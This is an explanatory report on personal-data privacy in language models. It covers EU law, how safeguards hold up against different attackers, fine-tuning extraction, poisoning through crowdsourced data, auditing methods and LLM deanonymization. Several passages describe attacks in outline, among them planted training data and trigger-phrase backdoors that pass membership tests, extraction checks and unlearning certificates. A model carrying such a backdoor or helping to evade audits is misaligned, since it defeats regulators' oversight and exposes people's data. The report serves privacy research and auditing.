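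Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that developers often rely on legitimate interests already, and that the new article would give this disputed practice firm legal support. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions would apply even if it left them out. From the opposite side, Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticized an earlier Council draft for leaving too much to regulators whose strict interpretations had created the need for reform.

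The Commission also proposed an exception for especially sensitive data, such as health information. According to a Council of the EU discussion paper, it would apply when a company does not intend to process such data but some remains anyway, provided the company takes appropriate precautions. The sentence about the baker's son fits this description quite well. White reports that the Council's October position still provides a way to use sensitive data in AI training and adds safeguards.

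None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two of the Parliament's committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights. But the Parliament's political camps still disagreed strongly in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). For now, a developer in the EU who wants to treat a model's weights as outside the GDPR has to satisfy the board's test.

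## How much protection is left as the attacker gains access

Under EU law, whether a model is anonymous depends partly on who can access it. The strength of each safeguard also depends on who has access. The table below shows how much protection each of the five layers gives against each of the five attackers. It assumes that each layer worked as intended, so "cleaned data" means the developer found and removed the detail the attacker wants.

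| Attacker | Cleaned data | DP training | Unlearning | Output filter | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Strong: the detail is absent | Strong, except for repeated text | Good: plain questions fail | Good: nobody is trying to evade it | Partial: victims rarely find out |
| Skilled user of a hosted model | Strong: no prompt can retrieve it | Strong for rare text, however many prompts | Mixed: token probabilities can give the answer away | Weak: rewording and repeated tries | Partial: logs may identify the user |
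| Fine-tuning customer | Strong: tuning cannot revive absent text | Strong for rare text: the proof covers later training | Weak: a little tuning reverses it | Partial: refusals weaken, outside filters stay | Partial: the company knows its customer |
| Holder of the weights | Strong: nothing to find | Strong for rare text: the proof covers the weights | Weak: tuning, or comparing versions | None: the holder leaves it out | Weak: the holder may be anonymous |
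| Planter of training data | Strong for removed details, but planted text gets in | Strong for rare text, whatever else is in the data | Depends on later access | Depends on later access | Weak: the planter is hard to trace |

An ordinary user faces every layer of protection and doesn't try to get past any of them. A skilled user can reword a request and repeat it thousands of times, which is how researchers got long passages of books out of commercial chatbots. If the service shows token probabilities, a skilled user may also notice an answer that unlearning has pushed to the bottom of the ranking.

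A customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken any protection the developer built into its weights, including refusal training and unlearning. But the company still runs its own filter on the customer's copy, and in the book experiments described below, Gemini's filter kept blocking some recitations after fine-tuning.

Only data cleaning and differential privacy remain dependable against an attacker who has the model's weights. If the model was trained with differential privacy, fine-tuning it can't raise the chance of extraction above the limit set by the privacy guarantee. That limit is too high to help when the text appears in many records, and VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, reproduced some widely repeated passages.

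An attacker who plants documents in the training data needs some other access later to collect the results. The DP guarantee holds whatever the other records contain, so planted documents can't weaken it for the piano teacher's single listing, provided the attacker doesn't control the training run.

### Published and stolen weights

Anyone who downloads the weights, or steals them from a company's servers, can run the model without the company's output filter, rate limits, account checks or logs. Refusal training comes with the weights, but the new holder can remove it with further training.

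A company that hosts its model can correct a leak by replacing its own copy. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but other people will already have fine-tuned the old one, merged it with other models and published the results. The CNIL built a tool called Genmod to trace these related models, releasing it in November 2025 and an improved version in August 2026. Given an open-weight model, Genmod lists its ancestors and descendants using public records from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The CNIL says the tool is meant to start from a model that has memorized personal data and find relatives that may have kept that data.

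If the piano teacher found her number in one open model, Genmod could give her a list of others to check. The list wouldn't show which of them contain the number, because a descendant may have lost it during further training. She would then have to approach each publisher separately. Private copies and unpublished descendants don't appear in public records.

### Fine-tuning that brings back memorized text

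The most widely discussed evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and compared the output with the books.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning, the longest verbatim passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to extract text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on invented stories had much less effect, which suggests that fine-tuning extracts more text when it uses material similar to the model's original training data.

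The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book's words. A word counted as reproduced if it fell within a run of at least five words that matched any of the outputs, with 100 outputs for each passage.

In September 2026, Cooper (2026) objected to the measure in detail in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who had worked on the earlier extraction of books from commercial models, argues that five words are far too few, when the usual threshold of fifty tokens is about 37 words. The summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model could sometimes reassemble a short phrase without having memorized it. The proper check would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which Liu and colleagues did not do. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories, it still scored 19.4% on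 *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest verbatim passage did not grow.

Cooper also disputes that such output could replace a purchased book, because the matches are scattered fragments and putting them in order requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. But Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction, and that fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorized earlier.

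Figures in the current version of the paper by Liu and colleagues support much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on Murakami and tested other authors, the average score was 48.5%, but matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of that score. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of an average book. Some cases were extreme, with GPT-4o reproducing 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of that length. Liu and colleagues also added a comparison of books with output written for unrelated books, where the average score was 11.1%. This gives some idea of how much text matches by chance, but it can't measure how much a summary reveals about its own book.

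The clearest evidence that fine-tuning restores memorized text comes from one model, Llama 3.1 405B, at three stages. The original model scored 92% on one book and reproduced 2,680 consecutive words verbatim. After Meta trained it to be a chatbot, it scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the tested books. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised those scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The five-word measure inflates all these scores, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall and recovery.

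These rates are a poor guide to phone numbers, because Liu and colleagues found that models recalled popular books much better than obscure ones, and the piano teacher's listing appears on only one page or eight. Two other experiments tested personal data directly, both using email addresses from the Enron archive.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models by rewarding correct answers to 1,052 factual questions. The questions contained no email addresses. They then asked the models for 200 real email addresses, none of which followed a common pattern such as firstname.surname.

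| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so they weren't just guessing more freely. DeepSeek refused as often as before, so a company checking only refusal rates would have missed the change. The figures may be somewhat high because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. The Enron archive is also a famous public dataset, and its addresses are probably much easier to recall than most people's.

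The other experiment was a deliberate attack that used no real private records. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught six small models the addresses, then trained them on other text until they recalled fewer of them. Fine-tuning the models on material they had generated raised recovery of the addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the same change to the weights raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses and had no effect on a matched model that had not.

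The attack was much weaker on arbitrary pairings, where the name doesn't help to predict the answer. This is reassuring for the piano teacher, whose number has nothing to do with her name. The attack was also much weaker after unlearning with NPO. In PrivUn, however, fine-tuning on 50 real examples recovered more than half of the details that NPO had removed, so having genuine records seems to help an attacker a great deal.

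### Protection methods compared on fine-tuned models

A hospital or company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can choose among several safeguards, and researchers have compared some of them on the same data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They trained Llama models to write follow-up plans, a task that doesn't require patients' names. They gave each model the real text leading up to a name, along with the name's first letter, and counted how often it completed the name correctly.

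The three methods tested were DP, UnDial (an unlearning method), and DPO, which here trained the model to prefer text with the personal details masked. The figures for the smallest fine-tuned models are averages over several training runs, and the rest are single results.

| Correct names | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25 | 40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 57 | 48 |
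| DP | 27.3 | 23 | 50 |
| UnDial | 29.0 | 37 | 51 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 26 | 3 |

For the smallest model, even the best method, DP, cut the leaks by only about 40%. The number of different names fell only from an average of 14 to 13. For the largest model, DP appeared to have no effect, while DPO almost eliminated the leaks.

In the top row, the 8-billion-weight model completed 83 names correctly before it had seen any of the hospital's records, presumably because some surnames are common or the surrounding text gives them away. DP can't prevent guesses that don't depend on the records, so a count of 50 is not evidence that it failed. DPO's count of 3 is far below what the model got without seeing the records, so DPO must be suppressing names in general. That is useful for a hosted service, but someone who holds the weights might be able to undo it, as fine-tuning did to a similar method in PrivUn.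 Szep and colleagues tested only attackers who query the model.

A newer method tries to separate what a model learns about a task from what it learns about one person. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split the training data in half and train a reference model on one half. While they train the main model on the other half, they add a penalty for each token:

penalty = w × max(0, log p(main) − log p(reference) − t)

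Here p is the probability that each model gives to the correct token, w sets the strength of the penalty, and t is a tolerance, usually zero. Both models can learn how a discharge letter is normally worded, so their probabilities for such wording are similar and the penalty is small. Only the main model has seen a particular patient's phone number, so the penalty discourages it from making those digits more probable than the reference model does, without anyone having to label the personal data.

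Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested TRAP on student essays, synthetic job applications and medical cases, with models of 70 million to 8 billion weights. They compared it with DP and more than a dozen other methods, and judged each by the most successful of four membership tests. TRAP removed most of the memorization with little loss of quality. DP gave similar protection only when the model lost most of what it had gained from fine-tuning.

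In the hardest test, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random four-digit number that the model could learn only by memorizing it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model memorized the numbers almost perfectly, even though the usual measure of training quality looked healthy. TRAP brought detection close to the level of an untrained model. Twenty numbers are too few to rank methods precisely, and nobody has tested TRAP against an attacker who adapts to it. TRAP also has no formal guarantee, and its main model learns from only half the data.

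Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, offer a guarantee. They train two models on separate halves of the data and combine the models' predictions for every token, so that neither model alone can make a token much more probable. They also keep most of the combined predictions close to those of the model before fine-tuning.

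Suppose one model has memorized the piano teacher's seven-digit number and gives each correct digit a probability of 91%, while the other gives each of the ten possible digits 10%. The memorizing model alone produces the whole number about 52% of the time. An older rule takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales the results to add up to one. Each correct digit then has a probability of 53%, and the whole number about 1.1%. Segal and colleagues instead compare how likely each digit is relative to the other digits under each model. This reduces the probability of each correct digit to 15% and of the whole number to less than two in a million, even before their further adjustment.

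The full method was tested on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers, with 50 passes of training to encourage memorization. An attacker recovered 73% of the complete numbers from an unprotected model, 15% under the older rule, and less than 0.1% from the protected system. On three other datasets, the protected system predicted the next token at least as accurately as the unprotected model, though the unprotected model had trained on only half as much data.

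The guarantee applies only to someone who queries the combined system. A person who obtains the weights of both models can directly query the one that memorized the teacher's number. The guarantee also assumes that each sensitive record is in only one half of the data. If the number is in both halves, both models may memorize it, and combining them gives little protection.

### Planted training data

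Companies sometimes fine-tune on conversations that users submit or have with a chatbot. A malicious user can contribute examples designed to make the finished model repeat other people's contributions. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, using four models and about 5,000 genuine training examples. The attacker saw only the finished model's answers and did not know which model the company had started from.

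With 50 planted examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% for another. The increase was usually smaller when the attacker could only chat with the company's model rather than write both sides of the planted conversations.

The planted examples looked like ordinary contributions, so they were hard to filter out. In a test with 100 planted examples, the best filter overall caught 39% of them, and most of the examples it flagged were not planted. A language model used as a judge caught about 4%.

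These rates don't apply directly to personal data, because the questions were about mathematics and programming, where a nearly correct copy may be as useful as the original. A phone number is useless unless it is exact. But Furukawa and Oprea cite earlier work in which planted data increased leaks of personal details. They also found that companies can reduce the risk by training only on the answers in each conversation, so that the model doesn't learn to predict what users wrote.

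### When layers add up

Deduplication and differential privacy work well together because each copy of a phone number weakens the DP guarantee. If the piano teacher's number appears in eight records and ε is 2, the smaller of the two DP limits given earlier caps an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try at 88%. Removing six copies lowers the cap to 5 in a million, so even imperfect deduplication can make a weak guarantee useful.

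Deduplication helps Segal and colleagues' method for a different reason. If a developer randomly assigns eight copies of the listing to two halves of the data, the chance that they all land in the same half is 2 × (½)⁸, or less than 1%. The guarantee would therefore almost never cover the listing if it appeared on eight pages, but it would cover a single copy.

Other combinations have given mixed results. Szep and colleagues applied DPO to a model they had trained with DP, and it leaked more names under repeated sampling than a model trained with DPO alone. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had more success combining TRAP with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They suggest that LoRA limits how much the model can store and TRAP influences what it stores.

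Layers of protection that depend on the same condition can all fail at once. A company that combines refusal training, unlearning and an output filter might be well protected while it keeps the weights private. But anyone who steals the weights can immediately run the model without the filter, and a little fine-tuning may undo the refusal training and unlearning.

A similar problem arises when a company uses one detector both to scrub its training data and to filter its output. Suppose the detector misses 5% of phone numbers. The chance that a number gets past both safeguards is the chance that the scrubber misses it, multiplied by the chance that the filter also misses a number the scrubber missed:

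- Unrelated detectors: 5% × 5% = 0.25%
- The same detector, making the same mistakes: 5% × 100% = 5%

Out of a million numbers, two unrelated detectors would together miss 2,500, while a shared detector would miss 50,000 even if it were used twice.

The same detector may do somewhat better the second time because the surrounding text has changed. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, caught far more phone numbers when a clue came before them. It might miss the teacher's number in a page footer but catch it when a chatbot writes "her phone number is". An attacker can remove that advantage by asking the chatbot for the digits alone.

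## Can a test show that a model holds no personal data?

Comparing safeguards by attacker assumes that each one worked as intended, which someone has to check. An EU regulator wants proof that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant. A developer who has made a model unlearn the piano teacher's number wants to certify that the number is gone. If the teacher sues, a court needs evidence that the chatbot learned the number in training rather than from a web search.

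Auditors have three main methods. They can plant invented secrets in the training data and look for them afterwards, use membership inference, or try to extract text as an attacker would.

| Audit | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secrets | The model memorizes records like the planted ones, provided that nobody could have guessed them | The attacks tried did not recover these secrets; real records may differ |
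| Membership inference | The model probably trained on the text, though perhaps nobody can get it out | Very little, because the test often misses text the model did train on |
| Attempted extraction | An attacker can get this text out | This method failed on the texts tried |

### Planting secrets

The auditor invents a few hundred phone numbers, puts each after its own sentence, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor prompts the model with every sentence and counts how many numbers it reproduces. The numbers left out of the training data show how often the model gets the digits right by luck. Hubble used a version of this method with its invented biographies.

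Only someone who controls the training data can plant secrets in it, so a regulator who receives a finished model can't use this method. The planted text also has to resemble the real data, because a number planted once in a tidy sentence is a poor guide to whether the model will leak one that appears in the footers of eight web pages.

Developers also plant secrets to check whether a model meets its DP guarantee. Che and colleagues prove that recovering a secret counts against the guarantee only if the secret was hard enough to guess. For success rates up to one half under pure DP, the condition is

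κ < s / e^ε

where s is the share of planted secrets that the auditor recovers and κ is the best success rate possible without the model. Suppose ε is 2 and the auditor recovers half of the secrets. The guarantee is broken only if blind guessing would succeed less than 6.8% of the time. Invented phone numbers easily pass this test. Birth months do not, because a blind guess is right one time in twelve, so recovering half of them is consistent with the guarantee.

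Che and colleagues showed how easily an auditor can go wrong. They fine-tuned a model with 410 million weights at an ε of 4 and planted short strings of natural-looking text. At that ε, they counted a string as hard enough to guess if the best guess made without the model would succeed less than about once in 545 tries. Guessing without the model recovered 32.1% of the strings that were too easy and none of the 39 that were hard enough. A common shortcut measures how improbable the chosen string is, instead of how often the best guess would be right. In one set of 240 strings, it wrongly classified 140 easy ones as hard enough.

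### How well membership inference works

To test whether a model was trained on a document, an auditor computes a score from the probability the model gives to each token. A model can predict some text easily without having trained on it, so the auditor also scores similar documents that were not in the training data and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organizations to try out an audit tool, describes a more elaborate version. The auditor trains several comparison models, some with the document and some without it, and checks which group the audited model resembles.

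Many published tests of this method were flawed. Researchers often took the training examples from older web pages and the non-training examples from newer ones, so the two groups also differed in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers beat the best published attacks on several such benchmarks without ever querying the model.

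To avoid this problem, Banaei and colleagues repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose data and training recipe are public. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the 50 billion tokens of training text. The model's developer had already published a version trained on the same text in the same order, without the added documents. This gave them a nearly perfect comparison model, which no real attacker would have.

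The researchers' main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model trained on one document once and never on the other. Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the other document in the pair. The effect was in the expected direction in 85.4% of pairs, but it varied too much to identify individual documents reliably. When the researchers set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, it flagged only 3.8% of the used ones.

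If an auditor screened 100,000 documents, including 200 that the model was trained on, the test would flag about eight of those 200 and about 1,000 of the others. More than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

When Banaei and colleagues adjusted each document's score for its uncertainty, the share caught rose to 8.8%, and adding a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. Results depended heavily on the type of text. Even without the adjustment, separate thresholds caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

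The next table shows how much the comparison model matters. The ranking score is the same measure used in the Hubble test, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column uses a separate threshold for each source, again with 1% false alarms. The last column gives the number of matched pairs an auditor needs for an 80% chance of showing that the model trained on a collection.

| Comparison model | Ranking score | Documents caught | Pairs needed |
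|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same order | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| Published version from before this stage | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |

Without a comparison model, the best score was 0.566, close to the 0.54 that the simple attack on Hubble achieved for passages inserted once. An outsider who tests a closed commercial model usually has no comparison model, so a negative result is almost no evidence that the model holds no personal data.

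Membership inference works much better for collections than for single documents. The owner of the village forum, with hundreds of posts, might be able to show that a model trained on them, but the baker's eldest son would find this much harder with only one sentence. Even the forum's owner would need comparable posts that the model had not seen. Training on some scientific papers also made other papers more probable, and this effect was larger than that of including a paper itself in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test falsely indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers, and using more documents does not correct this error.

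Text is easier to detect when it is repeated in the training data. For scientific papers, the share detected rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These figures are approximate because the researchers had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. On average, 89% of the effect remained after the model was trained further to become a chatbot.

The experiment also qualifies the advice to place sensitive data early in training. Documents from the first sixth of this stage lost about four fifths of their initial effect, but that effect had been much larger to begin with because training changes the weights more at the beginning of the stage. By the end, these documents were about as detectable as those added later. Early text did fade in Hubble, which followed models through their whole training, while this experiment covered only a late stage of training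 for one small model.

### Attempted extraction

The auditor gives the model the opening of a training passage, has it produce several continuations, and picks the one most likely to be the real text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this procedure on GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model. They used 1,000 passages that each occurred once in its training data and generated 20 continuations per passage.

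The top choice was right at most 51% of the time, on a benchmark whose makers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. The researchers tried ten alternatives to choosing the continuation to which the model gave the highest probability, and none did noticeably better. They then used the same methods to decide which top choices to trust. The best method accepted 41% of correct continuations when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

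An auditor can check each continuation against the training data, but a journalist who gets a stranger's phone number from a chatbot often can't tell whether it is invented.

A negative result can put an upper limit on the leak rate, but only for the attack the auditor used. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 people at random from the training data and fails to extract any of their phone numbers. The attack probably works on fewer than 0.3% of the people in the data. If the data includes ten million people's numbers, that could still be almost 30,000 people. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person in the data.

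The result also depends on which passages are tested, as the two very different tests of VaultGemma showed. A sample drawn evenly from the training data may miss the heavily repeated text that leaks most easily.

### When memorization and extraction come apart

One kind of test can't reliably stand in for another. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work by Hayes and colleagues in which the texts most exposed to membership inference were not necessarily the easiest to extract. Che and colleagues prove that the gap between exposure to membership inference and ease of extraction can be extreme in both directions for tests that use only the model's loss on a text, a measure of how improbable the text's tokens are under the model.

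A text can be memorized but practically impossible to extract. Suppose a model has narrowed each digit of a secret number to two possibilities and gives each a probability of 50%. A seven-digit number would then be about 78,000 times as probable as it would be by chance, so a membership test would flag it. But the model would give the same probability to 127 wrong numbers. This would not protect the piano teacher, because an attacker could call all 128 numbers in a day or two. With 40 digits, however, there would be about a trillion equally likely candidates, too many for an attacker to try.

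Che and colleagues built a model like this with 256 equally likely candidates for each secret. A loss-based test distinguished the secrets from other text perfectly, but a list of 16 guesses included the right one in 1 of 16 cases, the rate expected by chance. They trained the model on data designed to produce this pattern, and it is unknown whether ordinary training ever does.

The opposite case is more worrying for a regulator. A model can behave normally when tested on a private text and its opening words, yet release the text in response to an unrelated phrase. Tests that look only at the text itself miss this. Che and colleagues consider the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, in which unusual prompts made it output memorized text, a real-world example.

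They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning two models with about 1.4 and 1.5 billion weights. The trigger phrase released the planted text in at least 98% of attempts, but prompting with the opening of that text never released it. An auditor using the standard extraction test would therefore have passed both models.

The best of the common membership tests worked better on longer secrets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught between 8% and 23% of cases when the secret was one or two tokens long, and at least 94% when it was 16 tokens long. A stronger test, which trains its own comparison models, flagged every fine-tuned model. To evade it, the researchers had to change how the model was served instead of fine-tuning it. No membership test did better than chance on the resulting system, which still released the secret every time. Inspecting the company's software could have revealed the change,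 so an auditor may need access to more than the model's answers.

Certificates of removal have the same weakness. Che and colleagues planted two secrets in each of two models, one in the ordinary way and one behind a trigger, then applied two unlearning methods until both secrets appeared forgotten on a standard check. With NPO, one of the methods, recovery of the ordinary secret fell from 92% to 2% in one model and from 83% to 12% in the other. The trigger still released the second secret every time in three of the four combinations of model and method, and in 81% of attempts in the fourth. The audit of unlearned postcodes failed for a similar reason, because asking the usual question checked only one place where the answer could be found.

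Only someone who controls the training run can produce the full effect, and an honest developer has no reason to try, so the result matters most when a company has an interest in passing the audit. Che and colleagues also prove that querying a model, however many times, cannot reveal how much one record changed it. Two training procedures can produce identical models even though the record made a large difference in one and none in the other.

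### PANAME, the French audit library

Until recently, a company that wanted to run these tests had to assemble them from research code. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), which announces a French project to build a common tool, says that the literature was scattered, the published code needed a lot of work before companies could use it, and nobody had standardized the tests. The CNIL runs the project with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and the research institute Inria.

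The partners released the first version as open-source software in December 2026, after a trial with about thirty volunteer companies. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* describes five steps:

1. Connect the software to the model, either through an API or by loading a model file.
2. Set up the data to test.
3. Run the attacks.
4. Calculate measures of risk.
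5. Generate a report.

The attacks include membership inference and two others described in the CNIL's call for testers. In attribute inference, the auditor knows part of a person's record and tries every possible value for the missing part, such as income. If the model is much more confident with €80,000 than with €20,000, the higher figure is probably the one in the training data. In reconstruction, the auditor starts from random noise or an empty text and keeps adjusting it until the model classifies it as a particular person's record. Reconstruction is mainly useful for models that classify data, such as face recognition systems, because an auditor can prompt a model that writes text directly.

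Some attacks work with black-box access and others need the weights. A successful test recovers personal data, so testing can itself involve processing such data. The CNIL therefore told participants to use only models and data they had obtained lawfully, run the tests in a secure environment and limit who had access.

PANAME's makers warn that a negative result cannot rule out leaks. They plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027. A standard tool makes results easier to compare, but developers also learn from it which attacks their models have to withstand. They could tune a model to resist those attacks without making it safer against others, which is a good reason to keep adding new attacks to the tool.

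### Careless releases

Defenders of testing can reply that most developers are not trying to hide anything and that even a crude test will catch an obvious mistake. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails from the Enron archive, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and took the most probable continuation.

| Numbers recovered | Email seen once | Seen twice | Seen five times |
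|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 94.4% |

Some numbers may also have appeared in other emails, which would raise these rates. Even so, a company about to release a model like this would find the problem within minutes, without comparison models or expertise in privacy attacks.

This is a strong argument for making simple tests routine, especially after fine-tuning on private records. It supports stopping a release when a test finds a leak, but not treating a clean result as proof that a model is anonymous. If a company finds a leak, applies a quick fix and then passes the same test, the fix may only have blocked the one prompt tested.

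### Tests compared with proofs

The proof behind differential privacy covers every possible attack, whereas a test covers only the methods and records the auditor tried. But a test is run on the model the developer actually built, so it can reveal errors in code that the proof assumes is correct, or leaks of text that appears in too many records for the guarantee to protect.

A test can seldom confirm a DP guarantee, because the guarantee usually allows far more leakage than occurs. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a model under 28 combinations of ε and number of copies, and found no measurable memorization in any of them. Only eight combinations had a theoretical limit low enough for their test to detect a violation. In the other twenty, a faulty implementation could have leaked more than they observed and still stayed within the limit.

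If somebody can specify a detail, searching the training data gives better evidence that the model doesn't hold it than any test of the model. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training text for passages of at least 40 words that matched their documents, and dropped 156 documents that the model might already have seen. A developer could search for the piano teacher's seven digits in the same way, allowing for different spacing. If the number is missing from the data for every stage of training, the model can't have memorized it. The search would miss a number written out in words, and it requires access to the data, which most companies keep secret. The searcher must also know what to look for, and the baker's son may not know that the sentence about him exists.

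## Privacy harms that do not depend on memorized data

A chatbot can find a piano teacher's phone number on her web page even if a search of the training data shows that the underlying model never saw it. Some researchers argue that focusing on memorization misses much of the danger, because a model can also harm privacy with text it receives after training. It can infer traits from what someone writes, link an anonymous account to a name, or gather scattered details through live search. It can also make up false claims about a real person. Cleaning the training data, differential privacy and unlearning do little or nothing to prevent these harms.

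### Inferring traits from what people write

GPT-4 correctly placed the writer of a Reddit comment in Melbourne because the comment complained about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common there. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early large study of such inferences.

The researchers sampled 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably sure of, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers would.

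The labels were the researchers' judgments, not facts the users had confirmed, and the comments came from forums where people tend to reveal such things. The 85.5% therefore measures how well GPT-4 could replace a human profiler, and its accuracy for a typical internet user may be lower. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because when Staab and colleagues checked whether models had memorized the comments, they found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

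When a commercial anonymization tool removed places, names, ages, dates and similar details from the text, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the traits tested, the tool helped most when the writer had stated the trait outright, cutting accuracy from 85% to 44%. It helped less when a human had needed to infer the trait, because such a tool can delete "Melbourne" but not an indirect clue like "hook turn". In those cases, accuracy fell only from 78% to 64%.

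GPT-4 could infer more than the eight traits the researchers chose. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that used the same model to infer an average of 86 traits per Reddit user.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A few traits can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic finding that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. The researchers tested whether language models could carry out the whole process of identification, from reading anonymous posts to naming the person who wrote them.

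In the first experiment, researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

The researchers also built a cheaper method for large numbers of accounts. One model summarizes each person's posts, and software finds the 100 most similar candidates. Other models then pick the likeliest match and give it a confidence score, so the attacker can discard doubtful matches. The researchers used this method to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The table shows how many they found when they required 90% or 99% of the proposed matches to be right.

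| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then model reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide. They also tried to identify scientists from 33 interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model gave names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

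Every LinkedIn profile in the table had a matching account, whereas a real attacker will often be looking for someone who isn't there. In a separate experiment with Reddit accounts, the researchers estimated that they could still link at least 9% of the users who had a match, with 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had one. This estimate is much less secure. They calculate precision as

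m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of users who have a match, r is the share of those linked correctly, w is the share of those linked to the wrong account, and f is the share of users without a match whom the method links to somebody anyway. With m at 0.0001 and r at 9%, precision can reach 90% only if f is below about one in a million. The researchers tested 5,000 users without a match. Even if the method linked none of them, the true value of f could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then only about one link in 70 would be right. An attacker with a short list of suspects is therefore a better-documented threat than one who searches the whole internet.

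### Gathering details through live search

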